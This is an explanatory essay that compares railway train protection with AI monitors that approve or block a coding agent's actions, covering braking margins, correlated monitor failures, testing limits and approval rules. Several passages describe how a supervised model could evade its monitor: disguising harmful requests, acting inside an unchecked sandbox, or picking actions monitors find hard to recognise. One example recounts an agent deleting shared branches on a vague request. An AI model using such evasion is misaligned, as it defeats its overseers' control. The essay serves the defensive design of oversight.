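# Lessons from railway train control for AI systems that monitor other AI systems

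## How train control supervises a driver and how one AI model supervises another

Train control systems monitor how a driver handles a train and apply the brakes when the driver fails to slow down or stop in time. AI developers have begun to use a similar arrangement, in which one AI model does a job, such as writing and running code, and a second model checks what the first is about to do or has just done. Railways have spent decades learning how far they can rely on automatic checks and when people can do less of the checking themselves. AI developers now face the same questions with much less experience.

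Positive train control (PTC) is the US family of systems that stop or slow a train before it passes a limit if the driver fails to do so. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the European standard for sending the permitted distance and speed to the cab and enforcing them. In AI systems, a monitor is a model that checks the actions, output or reasoning of another model, called the supervised model.

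### What the computer on the train enforces

A movement authority is permission for a train to run to a stated point, within stated speed limits. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry, *Movement Authority (MA)*, includes supervision of speed in the definition. On many lines, a dispatcher in a control center sets the train's route, and the signaling system turns that route into a movement authority. The computer on the train then compares the authority with the train's position, direction and speed. According to *Commuter Rail and Positive Train Control*, a fact sheet from the American Public Transportation Association, a positive train control (PTC) system first warns the driver of a conflict and stops the train only if the driver does not act.

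US law requires PTC to prevent four kinds of accident, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Information Guide on Positive Train Control* (2022) sets out what the system has to do about each:

- **Collisions between trains.** PTC stops the train in many cases. In others it enforces restricted speed, which means slow enough to stop within half the distance the crew can see, and never above 20 mph.
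- **Overspeed derailments.** PTC enforces permanent speed limits, temporary slow orders and the lower speeds that apply through switches, the movable sections of track that send a train one way or another.
- **Entry into work zones.** PTC stops the train short of the zone unless the dispatcher or the worker in charge has let it in.
- **Running through a wrongly set switch.** PTC enforces restricted speed where the line has signals, and generally a full stop where it has none.

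Congress required positive train control (PTC) after a 2008 collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. By the end of 2020, PTC was running on 57,536 route miles, about 41% of the US network.

Many accidents fall outside the four types. APTA lists collisions at road crossings, people trespassing on the track, and derailments caused by defects in the track or the train. The gaps inside the four types are more instructive. The computer can hold a train to 20 mph, but it doesn't measure how far the crew can see around a bend, so a train at restricted speed can still run into the back of another one. The regulator also describes a worker who asked for a work zone on the wrong main track. PTC protects the zone that the dispatcher has entered, even if the workers are on a different track.

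Most PTC systems are overlays, meaning safety systems added to an existing way of working that stays in force. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) also uses the word "overlay" in its definition. The driver still obeys signals and rules, and PTC does nothing if all goes well. But faults in the existing system can also affect the overlay. PTC usually relies on the signal system to detect other trains, and if that detection fails, the signal behind an undetected train may show proceed. The Federal Railroad Administration warns that a following train could then be at risk of a rear-end collision even though PTC is working as designed.

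Railway engineers try to rule out such faults by making equipment fail-safe, so that a fault produces the safe outcome, usually a stopped train. The usual train detector is a track circuit, an electric current through the rails that a train's wheels short out. A broken wire affects the circuit as a train would, so the signal turns red. The circuit fails dangerously when a train's wheels don't short it, because the track then looks empty.

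### Why the computer has to act early

A train takes so long to stop that a correct decision can still come too late. The distance a train needs is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration:

d = v² / 2a

A train moving at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) with brakes that guarantee a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² needs 30² / (2 × 0.5) = 900 m to stop. If the computer applies the brakes with only 800 m left, the train passes the stopping point still moving at 10 m/s. A 10-second delay before the brakes take hold adds 10 × 30 = 300 m. At twice the speed, the braking distance alone would be 3,600 m. Calculating the distance for every speed gives a braking curve, and the computer must keep the train on the safe side of it.

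Guaranteeing that a train will stop in time requires a large margin. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) gives the example of a three-coach passenger train travelling at 160 km/h on a slight downhill. With its brakes at their nominal strength, that train would stop on level track in roughly 800 m. ETCS commands the emergency brake with about 1,530 m to go. The difference covers the slope, an error of up to 3% in the measured speed, 3.5 seconds for the brakes to build up, wet rails, and brakes that perform worse than they should. For underperforming brakes, the example allows only a one in 100 million chance that braking on dry rails will fall short of the assumed figure.

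The driver gets the first chance to act. A display tells the driver to start braking nine seconds before the permitted speed begins to fall. If the train then goes over the permitted speed, an audible warning sounds and the driver has four more seconds before ETCS takes over. The train travels 578 m in those 13 seconds, which brings its total to 2,107 m. For a high-speed train at 300 km/h, the total is 7,513 m.

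The agency treats the reliability of the computer separately from that of the brakes. The target is for the on-board equipment to miss a necessary brake command no more than once in a billion hours. Separate margins cover whether the brakes then work. The agency also criticises older systems that react only once a train has passed a red signal, likening them to "a parachute that opens up too close from the ground".

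### One action of a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI model that carries out a user's task by reading files, writing code and running commands on a computer, often for hours without anyone typing. Some of those commands are irreversible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor in the company's coding agent, gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a code project, which can be stored on the user's own machine or on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by matching a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them.

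With a monitor in place, the software around the agent holds the command and sends the monitor the user's messages and the commands the agent has issued. In the simplest design, the monitor scores how risky the action looks, and the software blocks anything above a threshold chosen by the developer. Anthropic's monitor reduces the score to a yes or a no. It runs a quick check that flags anything doubtful, then a slower check of the flagged actions in which it reasons step by step. Here the monitor's answer is to block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was permanent, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

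When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and refers the matter to a person. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without going through the monitor.

Few actions reach a human. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may edit certain files and run local commands but not use the network. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. It denied seven, and in four of those cases the agent found a safer way to carry on. That left three for the user, who would have had to review all 720 under manual approval.

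### Checking before the action or after it

These are blocking monitors, which must approve an action before it happens, whereas an after-the-fact monitor reviews the action once it is over. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) divide supervision in general in a similar way. They use "control" for measures that act beforehand or in real time to prevent a failure, and "oversight" for policy, governance and later review, which often serve to detect or correct failures.

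Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example of later review, in which a model graded the harm in sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged. On its scale from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Such a grade comes too late to prevent the harm, but it can help someone repair the damage or improve the blocking monitor. Later review can also cover a whole session at once, and it does not delay anyone's work.

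Some checks are harder to classify as before or after the fact. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes automated review of code that a model has already written, but this review can still happen before anyone runs the code. How late a check can come and still prevent harm depends on the kind of harm. There is plenty of time to catch a bug in unreleased code, but a deletion can't be stopped once the command has run.

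A train keeps moving while its computer calculates and its braking force builds up, but software can hold an agent's command for as long as the monitor needs. When an action can wait, a slow monitor therefore adds delay and expense but doesn't let the agent get any further before it is stopped.

### The parts side by side

| On the railway | With AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Supervised model | The model's output may mislead its monitor |
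| On-board computer | Monitor | The computer compares numbers; the monitor interprets text |
| Movement authority | User's request, written policy, sandbox limits | A request often leaves its limits unstated |
| Brake | Software that withholds the command | The software can hold an action before it starts |
| Dispatcher or crew | Human reviewer | The reviewer may see only the few cases passed on |

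The analogy is probably weakest for the movement authority. A train's computer receives a definite end point and speeds, while an AI monitor has to infer what the user has permitted from a sentence like "clean up old branches" and then enforce its own interpretation. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. The work zone on the wrong track is a related problem, but in that case a person had stated the limit wrongly and the computer enforced it exactly as stated.

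Drivers and models also differ in how they might defeat the check. PTC mostly guards against a driver who is tired, distracted or mistaken. A model could in principle work against its monitor, and Trębacz and colleagues say their monitor does not protect against this. A model hiding its intent could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which their monitor does not check. Anthropic addresses part of the problem by withholding the agent's own explanations from the monitor so that the agent cannot use them to persuade it, much as a train's computer takes no account of the driver's reasons.

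In *Digital Train Control*, the railway engineers Milburn and Erskine (2019) propose using AI on trains to spot obstacles and handle unexpected events, with conventional train protection supervising every command the AI gives. The AI could only tighten the limits on the train or lift restrictions it had itself imposed. They point out that the general standard for safety electronics classed AI as "positively not recommended" for anything above the lowest of its four safety integrity levels, which grade how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. Train protection normally has to meet the highest level. In their design a simple, predictable system supervises the AI, whereas in AI monitoring the supervisor is itself an AI model. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect monitors of this type ever to offer deterministic guarantees.

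### Earlier comparisons, and what an analogy can do

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on interrupting AI agents, traces the history of devices for stopping trains. One was the detonator, a small explosive charge that a guard placed on the rail to warn a following train. As trains got faster, the guard had to walk further back to leave them room to stop, until the method became impractical. The paper also describes the modern passenger alarm, which applies the brakes if someone pulls it at a platform. If someone pulls it between stations, the train keeps going and the driver chooses where to stop, because passengers may be safer at the next platform. Halting an AI agent can also be unsafe, since an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than before.

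An unsigned essay, *The Execution Gap in Safety-Critical Systems*, starts from interlocking, the equipment that keeps a signal at red unless the route is clear and correctly set at that moment. It argues that an AI agent may act on a permission that was sound when someone granted it but no longer is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on a wider set of critical systems, including aircraft flight control, and first ask of any AI system what exactly it is.

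Some doubt that such borrowing will be easy. The 2026 post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* responds to a complaint by OpenAI's Joshua Achiam that people worried about AI catastrophe had dismissed the safety practices of other engineering fields. It opens by remarking that almost nobody working on the alignment of advanced AI calls for writing a specification. Train control has a specification detailed enough to set how many seconds a driver gets to react, but it is not obvious what the equivalent document for a general-purpose agent would contain.

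The comparison between train control and AI monitors is an argument by analogy, based mainly on primary records. Railway experience shows how particular combinations of driver, computer and crew have held up or failed, which suggests what to look for in a monitor, but it cannot be used to estimate how many bad actions a given monitor will miss. The railway evidence consists of rules and approvals, accident investigations, operating records and the history of driverless lines, along with studies of people who back up automatic systems. The AI evidence consists of experiments in which one model checks another and developers' own accounts of the monitors they run.

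## Theory: how much safety a second checker adds

A developer whose monitor misses too many harmful actions may add a second monitor. Suppose each has a miss rate of 1%, meaning that it passes one bad action in a hundred, and the software blocks any action that either monitor flags. A bad action then gets through only if both monitors miss it. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of bad actions, or 0.01%. That would be a hundredfold improvement over one monitor, but the real improvement is almost certainly smaller.

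### When both checkers share a weakness

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if a miss by one monitor makes a miss by the other no more likely. A common-mode failure breaks this condition, because one cause defeats two or more protections meant to be independent. Engineers often allow for such failures with the beta-factor model, which Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, describe. It splits a component's failures into a share β, which have a cause in common with other components, and a share 1−β, which are the component's own. For two checkers that each miss a proportion p, the joint miss rate is roughly:

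P ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, shared misses contribute 0.1% and independent misses contribute 0.0081%. The total is about 0.108%, roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected if all misses were independent. Because nearly all of the total comes from shared misses, a third monitor with the same weakness would only reduce it to about 0.100%.

A β of 0.1 isn't especially pessimistic. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested values of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and other safety equipment. The values in the industry's handbook had been 5% to 7%. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites hardware data between 7% and 40%. Data for software are much scarcer, which Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) give as a reason for their work in *An Application of a Modified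 Beta Factor Method*. No handbook lists a β for a pair of language models, so a developer has to rely on experiments that measure how often the models' errors coincide.

Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as components improve. Testing may mostly remove the faults unique to one component and leave the shared ones. In the example above, halving each monitor's own misses without reducing the shared ones would lower the joint miss rate only from 0.108% to 0.102%.

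In the lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand recommends finding common causes by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or surroundings. For example, two pressure sensors connected to the same pipe tap both fail if the tap clogs. Two monitors share many of these similarities if they use the same base model, the same written policy and the same shortened log of the agent's actions. Railways can also have common-cause failures. On the Cambrian line in Wales in 2017, temporary speed limits disappeared from the signaling system and the backup check didn't reveal it.

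### Why separately built programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why two teams can't avoid these problems just by working apart and sharing nothing. Different teams might write many different programs to the same specification. For any given input, θ is the proportion of all these possible programs that would fail on it. θ is near zero for an easy input and higher for a hard one.

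If two programs are random draws from this population, both fail on a particular input with probability θ². Averaging over all the inputs that arrive in use gives:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The left side is the chance that both programs fail. On the right, (E[θ])² is that chance under independence, and Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though the teams never spoke to each other.

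The same reasoning applies to monitors. Suppose 90% of bad actions are easy to recognize, with a miss probability of θ = 0.001, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.1. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or about 1.1%. If misses were independent, two monitors would both miss a fraction 0.0109² ≈ 0.00012 of bad actions. The true fraction is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0010, about 8.4 times as high. Once one monitor has missed an action, the other has about a 9% chance of missing it too, because the action is probably one of the hard ones. This is equivalent to a β of about 0.08, even though the monitors share no components.

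Shared failures can matter even when programs rarely fail on average. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. Getting a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion inputs would take five programs if failures were independent, but it takes 17 in this example. If most of the programs fail on some inputs, adding more voters makes a wrong majority on those inputs more likely. A developer who follows the majority of several monitors runs this risk. Blocking whenever any one monitor objects avoids it but causes more false alarms.

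Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. This assumption is reasonable for radar echoes or tired drivers, but a model trying to evade its monitors would not choose its actions at random. If it could tell which actions were hard for the monitors to recognize and used only those, the pair in the example would miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them, ten times their ordinary rate.

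There is a more hopeful result for checkers that differ by design. Littlewood considers two kinds of component, A and B, whose difficulties θA and θB vary separately:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both monitors, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the pair misses fewer bad actions than two independent monitors would. Suppose 10% of bad actions are still hard for each monitor, but no action is hard for both. The joint miss rate falls to about 0.002%, less than a fifth of the independent figure. Littlewood thinks a negative covariance is unlikely in practice. Still, the formula is a reason for a developer to choose a second monitor for where it fails rather than for its average score. A fixed rule that blocks every deletion on a shared server may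 be a poor monitor overall but work very well alongside a language model that misreads what users have agreed to.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had proposed running several versions of a program and taking the majority answer, and some systems already did something similar. For example, Swedish State Railways controlled signals and switches around Gothenburg with two programs, and turned the signals red if the two disagreed.

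Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification for a simplified missile-defense system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

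Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. In two of the shared failures, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically correct, but computer rounding makes it go wrong in borderline cases. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Neither mistake came from an unclear specification. Programmers at different universities also shared faults, so a single teacher or course can't explain them.

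Extra versions did help. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs voting, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three voting would have been roughly one in a million, so the real rate was more than 30 times higher than the simple theory predicts.

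Knight and Leveson replied to their critics nearly five years after publishing their first results. Most of the criticism they addressed came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and his former students. These critics objected that the programs were small classroom exercises, that testing had been inadequate, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs in six languages, where only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 found before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can still cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently. They added that a NASA project with 20 programs had used a process similar to their critics' and had also found evidence against independent failures.

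The NASA result is the strongest part of the reply; the rest is one side's account of an angry dispute. The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines can't show how much correlation to expect in a large professional system. But Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the versions didn't fail independently on their problem, and that designers of critical systems shouldn't assume independence. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would probably do little to reduce the faults behind joint failures. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) points out that the question is practical again because language models can produce many versions of a program cheaply.

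### What testing can prove

One way to avoid these uncertainties is to test the two monitors together and count the bad actions that both miss. Suppose the pair catches all n bad actions in a test. If their true joint miss rate were p, the chance of catching all n would be (1−p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence.

A test of 300 bad actions without a miss supports a claim that the miss rate is at most about 1%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% takes 3,000 bad actions, and supporting the 0.01% predicted by the independence calculation takes 30,000. The test actions also have to resemble the bad actions that will occur in use. If only one real action in a thousand is bad, collecting 30,000 means searching 30 million actions, and someone has to find the bad ones without relying on the monitors under test.

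Railway targets are far too strict to demonstrate with this method. The usual figure for ETCS is 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per train-hour, or two per billion train-hours. Demonstrating it by testing alone would take 3 / (2 × 10⁻⁹) = 1.5 billion train-hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 trains running day and night would need about 171 years, and a significant change to the software could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

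Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical methods can't establish such low rates for software. They add that combining several versions doesn't solve the problem, because experiments can't establish at these levels that the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the dependability required of software is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and that demonstrating it is even harder. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

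Railways therefore begin with a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous event, and divide it among the parts of the system. In *Missing the Mark?*, Gabler and Hiremath give the example of a signaling system that fails to detect a train. They allow 5 × 10⁻⁸ such events per hour and divide this equally among 70 units, most of them devices that count a train's axles, so each unit is allowed about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Engineers can check much of the hardware against such a figure using known failure rates for its electronic parts.

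Software has no comparable failure rate, because it fails from design mistakes rather than wear. The strictest safety integrity level (SIL), SIL 4, corresponds to between one and ten dangerous failures in a billion hours. In practice, the level also determines how rigorously developers must specify, design, review and test the software. A SIL 4 label on a program is therefore mainly evidence about how developers built it, and nobody has measured its failure rate directly.

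A mathematical proof that software meets its specification covers every possible input, which testing can't do. Developers produced such a proof for the safety-critical software of the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. A proof can't reveal that the specification itself is wrong, however.

Neither approach transfers easily to a monitor that is itself a language model. Its behavior comes from training, so there is no line-by-line design to review, and no one has a complete specification of a "harmful action" to prove it against. Gabler and Hiremath report that the 2023 European standard for railway software marks AI as "Not Recommended" in SIL-rated systems. But developers can already apply the railway's methods to the ordinary software around the monitor, such as the code that holds a command until the monitor has answered or that keeps an agent inside its sandbox.

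### The cost of rare events

A monitor also has a false alarm rate, the share of good actions it flags. Suppose it detects 90% of bad actions and flags 2% of good ones. If 4% of actions are bad, 10,000 actions include 400 bad ones, and the monitor catches 360 of them. It also flags 192 of the 9,600 good ones. About 65% of its alarms are real, so a reviewer would have good reason to pay attention to them.

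Now suppose only 0.1% of actions are bad. Of 10,000 actions, ten are bad and the monitor catches nine. It also flags about 200 good actions, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. The monitor's catch rate and false alarm rate haven't changed, but a reviewer now has to check about 23 alarms to find each bad action. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

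A second monitor can help or hurt here, depending on how the developer combines the two. The table assumes that two such monitors err independently and that 0.1% of actions are bad.

| Action blocked if | Bad actions caught, of 10 | Good actions flagged, of 9,990 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, used alone, flags it | 9.0 | 200 | 4% |
| Either of two monitors flags it | 9.9 | 396 | 2% |
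| Both monitors flag it | 8.1 | 4 | 67% |

Anthropic's two-stage monitor follows the last rule, which saves people from most false alarms. But the slower second check can't catch bad actions that the quick first check missed, and it may clear some that the first check caught. A very sensitive first check limits how many bad actions get through. Correlated errors would make the results in the last row worse in particular. If both monitors flag the same harmless commands, the four false alarms could become dozens.

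How often real agents take bad actions therefore matters as much as the quality of the monitor. Bad actions should become rarer as the supervised models improve, so if the monitor's false alarm rate stays fixed, a growing share of its alarms will be false.

### Conditions that make a railway safe to stop

Railway engineers can work with such small hazard rates partly because they can define the dangerous event, measure how close the train is to it, and stop the train safely. AI work varies widely in how well it meets these conditions.

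ETCS has a single core hazard. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group (2022), an association of railways that use the system, defines it as exceeding the safe speed or distance "as advised to ETCS", which excludes cases where someone has given the system the wrong limit. UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), from the group of companies that supply the equipment, divides the target for that hazard among the parts. Even with this narrow definition, UNISIG's *ETCS Hazard Log* (2022) runs to 279 pages.

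The best argument that AI developers can do the same is that they don't need to define all harm. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) notes that no system is dependable in every respect, and says developers should state precisely what they are claiming. A developer could claim only that an agent will never write outside one folder, pay more than $500 or send data to an unapproved address. Train protection similarly became useful by covering only a few kinds of accident.

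But many of the worst actions are harmful only in context. Deleting a branch is routine if the user meant to do it, but disastrous if a colleague still needed it. The same goes for code with a subtle security flaw, or advice that is accurate but misleading. An agent can also get around a list of forbidden commands by writing a script that has the same effect as one of them. Payments, file access and network connections meet the condition fairly well. Open-ended research and advice mostly don't, and any narrow limit on them will miss much of what people worry about.

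Measurements are sometimes more accurate in software than on a train. A train has to estimate its speed from sensors that may be off by a few percent, whereas a computer can record exactly which bytes an agent changed. If the agent works inside a sandbox, the monitor can in principle have a complete record of its actions. But that record may not include the facts that determine whether an action is safe. It can show that the agent deleted a file without showing that the file was the only copy. Once an agent sends emails or changes a customer's systems, the monitor may not be able to see the consequences at all, and some of its evidence may be the agent's own reports.

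Milburn and Erskine describe a similar divide on railways. Driverless metros generally run on closed lines, with barriers that keep people and vehicles off the track. On open lines, drivers have to deal with trespassers, animals, fires, floods and road vehicles, and the manual for train drivers in Great Britain is 948 pages long. Running an AI agent in a sandbox is like running a train on a closed line, while giving it access to the open internet is more like moving the train to an open one.

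The argument over multi-version programs was also partly about whether stopping is safe. One critic maintained that a system fails only if it gives a wrong answer, so versions that merely disagree haven't caused a failure. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard any program that always aborts is perfectly reliable. The critic's position makes sense for the railway around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the signals red and the trains waited. Knight and Leveson's makes sense for flight control, which Eckhardt and Lee had in mind when they assumed that a critical system has no safe state in which to pause for repairs.

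A lot of AI work is closer to the railway. An agent writing code, analyzing data or drafting a document can usually wait an hour for a person, and the worst result is late work. Software can improve on trains by saving a copy of the current state before each risky step, so that a person can undo the step. Being able to pause and undo work is probably the strongest reason to expect blocking monitors to work.

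The argument that stopping is safe is much less convincing for an agent that keeps a live service running, responds to a cyberattack or manages a patient's medication. Doing nothing can cause harm in these cases, and every false alarm has consequences beyond the delay. Work that involves several linked changes, such as moving a database, falls in between. A monitor for such work must be able to identify the safe stopping points, which someone has to design before the agent starts.

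## Rules and approvals: how train control was introduced in stages

Nobody can test a train control system for long enough to prove that it almost never fails, so regulators have had to decide what other evidence to accept. In the United States, the evidence required depends on what the new system replaces. A railroad that adds PTC to a line where drivers still obey signals has to prove much less than one that wants to remove the signals. These rules took about 40 years to arrive, and during that time people died in accidents that the equipment could have prevented.

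### From Darien to a federal requirement

In the early 1920s, long before PTC, US railroads began using equipment that could warn a crew or stop a train automatically, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the final rule that set up the approval process. The equipment was expensive to maintain, and as passenger traffic declined after the Second World War, the government let railroads remove much of it.

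On August 20, 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists Darien as the first accident the board investigated that train control would have prevented. The board investigates accidents but can't make rules, so it asked the regulator to study requiring automatic train control. It repeated the request after later accidents, and in 1990 it put the idea on its first Most Wanted List of safety improvements.

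The regulator agreed that the technology would prevent accidents, but it told Congress in 1994 and again in 2004 that the safety benefits alone could not justify the cost of requiring it. Instead, it helped pay for trials. One project in Illinois aimed to produce a single standard system for all railroads. The design wasn't viable, but the work sped up the development of later systems. Amtrak had more success with a different system, which entered service on its Michigan line in 2001. The regulator raised the permitted speed to 95 mph as experience with the system grew, and in 2010 it was waiting for an independent assessment before allowing the full design speed of 110 mph.

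Two accidents built political support for requiring PTC. In January 2005, a wrongly set switch at Graniteville, South Carolina, sent a freight train into a parked one. Chlorine escaped from a ruptured tank car and killed nine people. In September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth and hit a freight train head-on. The commuter train's driver had been texting, according to the Belfer Center's *Positive Train Control*. The Rail Safety Improvement Act, which made PTC compulsory on many main lines, became law 34 days after the Chatsworth crash.

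The Act gave railroads until the end of 2015 to implement PTC. According to the Department of Transportation, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 about two months before it was due to pass, and allowed extensions to 2020. To qualify for an extension under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a railroad had to install all its PTC hardware and acquire the radio spectrum it needed by the end of 2018. Railroads finished days before the extended deadline. Progressive Railroading's *FRA* (2020) reports that the requirement covered 41 railroads and that the regulator had certified PTC on all the required lines.

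### Three standards of proof

The approval standards are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair*. Before a railroad can use a required PTC system, it has to submit a safety plan and obtain the regulator's certification. Every system must reliably guard against the four kinds of accident that PTC covers. Section 236.1015(e) then sets a different standard of proof for each type of system:

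| Type of system | Relation to the existing way of working | What else the railroad must show |
|---|---|---|
| Non-vital overlay | Added on top; not built to the railway safety principles in the rules | At least an 80% cut in the risk of the accidents PTC should prevent |
| Vital overlay | Added on top; built to those principles | Documents demonstrating that the finished system follows the principles |
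| Stand-alone | Replaces or materially changes it, or runs where no signals exist | With a high degree of confidence, that the system adds no unmitigated hazard |

The 80% refers only to the accidents that PTC is designed to prevent. The Federal Railroad Administration chose the figure because experience with earlier non-vital systems suggested that railroads could achieve it. The agency left a 20% margin because a cautious engineering analysis of non-vital equipment tends to predict more failures than actually occur.

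Rail unions objected to the margin, arguing that current technology could avoid dangerous failures and that the regulator therefore shouldn't treat any as acceptable. The regulator replied that no signal system is entirely free of them, and that it would be "unwise to defer the promise of PTC technologies by demanding perfection". The regulator had the better argument, because railroads were keeping their signals and drivers. If PTC missed an error, the railroad would still be as safe as it was before PTC, provided that drivers were as careful as before.

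That condition matters, and the rule covers it by requiring the 80% to take account of "all effects of the change". Suppose the system misses a share m of drivers' errors, and drivers make k times as many errors once they get used to having it. The remaining risk, as a share of the original, is:

remaining risk = m × k

The standard requires the number of driver errors that the system misses to be at most 20% of the number drivers made before it was installed. If drivers are as careful as before, the system can miss up to 20% of errors and still comply. If they make twice as many errors, it can miss only 10%. If they make five times as many and the system misses 20%, the railroad is no safer than before. The regulator therefore told railroads to explain how they would use training and checks to discourage drivers from relying too much on PTC.

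A vital overlay doesn't have to meet any percentage. The regulator wanted to require a numerical risk assessment only where it was needed, and it allowed a shorter one for engineers who had followed recognized principles. One principle is that no single failure may lead to an unacceptable hazard. Another is that the system must confirm that every condition for proceeding is met before it lets a train go, and must keep confirming it. A system that lets trains proceed unless it detects a fault would not meet this standard.

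The principles also require designers to ensure that when one piece of hardware or software checks another, the two are independent. If a common-mode failure exists, the designers' analysis can't assume that the failures are independent.

Even a vital system depends on information that isn't fail-safe. The 2010 rule acknowledges that the track database may contain surveying errors, the railroad's computers may have the wrong weight for a train, and a crew member may make a typing error.

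An AI monitor would probably have to meet the non-vital standard. No accepted design principles make a language model's own failures safe, so a developer can't earn approval by documenting how it followed such principles. The developer would need to show how much the monitor reduces harm in practice, after accounting for any harm that results from users watching the agent less closely because the monitor is there.

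### Why the burden grows when the old layer goes

An overlay only has to deal with errors that get past the existing protections. Suppose trains approach stopping points a million times, and drivers following signals fail to stop 100 times. An overlay that catches 80% of those errors leaves 20.

If the railroad removed the signals and relied on the new system to tell the driver when to stop, the system would have to handle all million approaches. A 20% failure rate would mean 200,000 failures. To match the driver and the overlay working together, the system could fail only 20 times, so it would have to work 99.998% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show why a system that does well as an overlay by cutting risk 80% can be far too unreliable to replace the signals.

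The Code of Federal Regulations requires a stand-alone system's risk assessment to examine the direct and indirect effects of every change in how the railroad operates. GE, a supplier, thought this was excessive. It argued that assessing a stand-alone system built on proven principles of vital signaling is not very different from assessing a vital overlay, although availability and the risks of running in a fallback mode matter more for the stand-alone system. The regulator agreed with much of this but promised closer oversight of stand-alone systems.

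GE's qualification is important. When an overlay fails, drivers still have the signals, and trains can continue under tighter speed limits. If a stand-alone system fails, the railroad needs another way to keep trains apart, and staff may have had little practice using it.

The old layer may also serve purposes beyond its official one. Track circuits are meant to detect trains, but they also help find broken rails, because a break can interrupt the current. A railroad that replaced them with radio reports of each train's position would lose this benefit. The rules require PTC to limit passenger trains to 59 mph and freight trains to 49 mph where there is no broken rail detection or equivalent safeguard.

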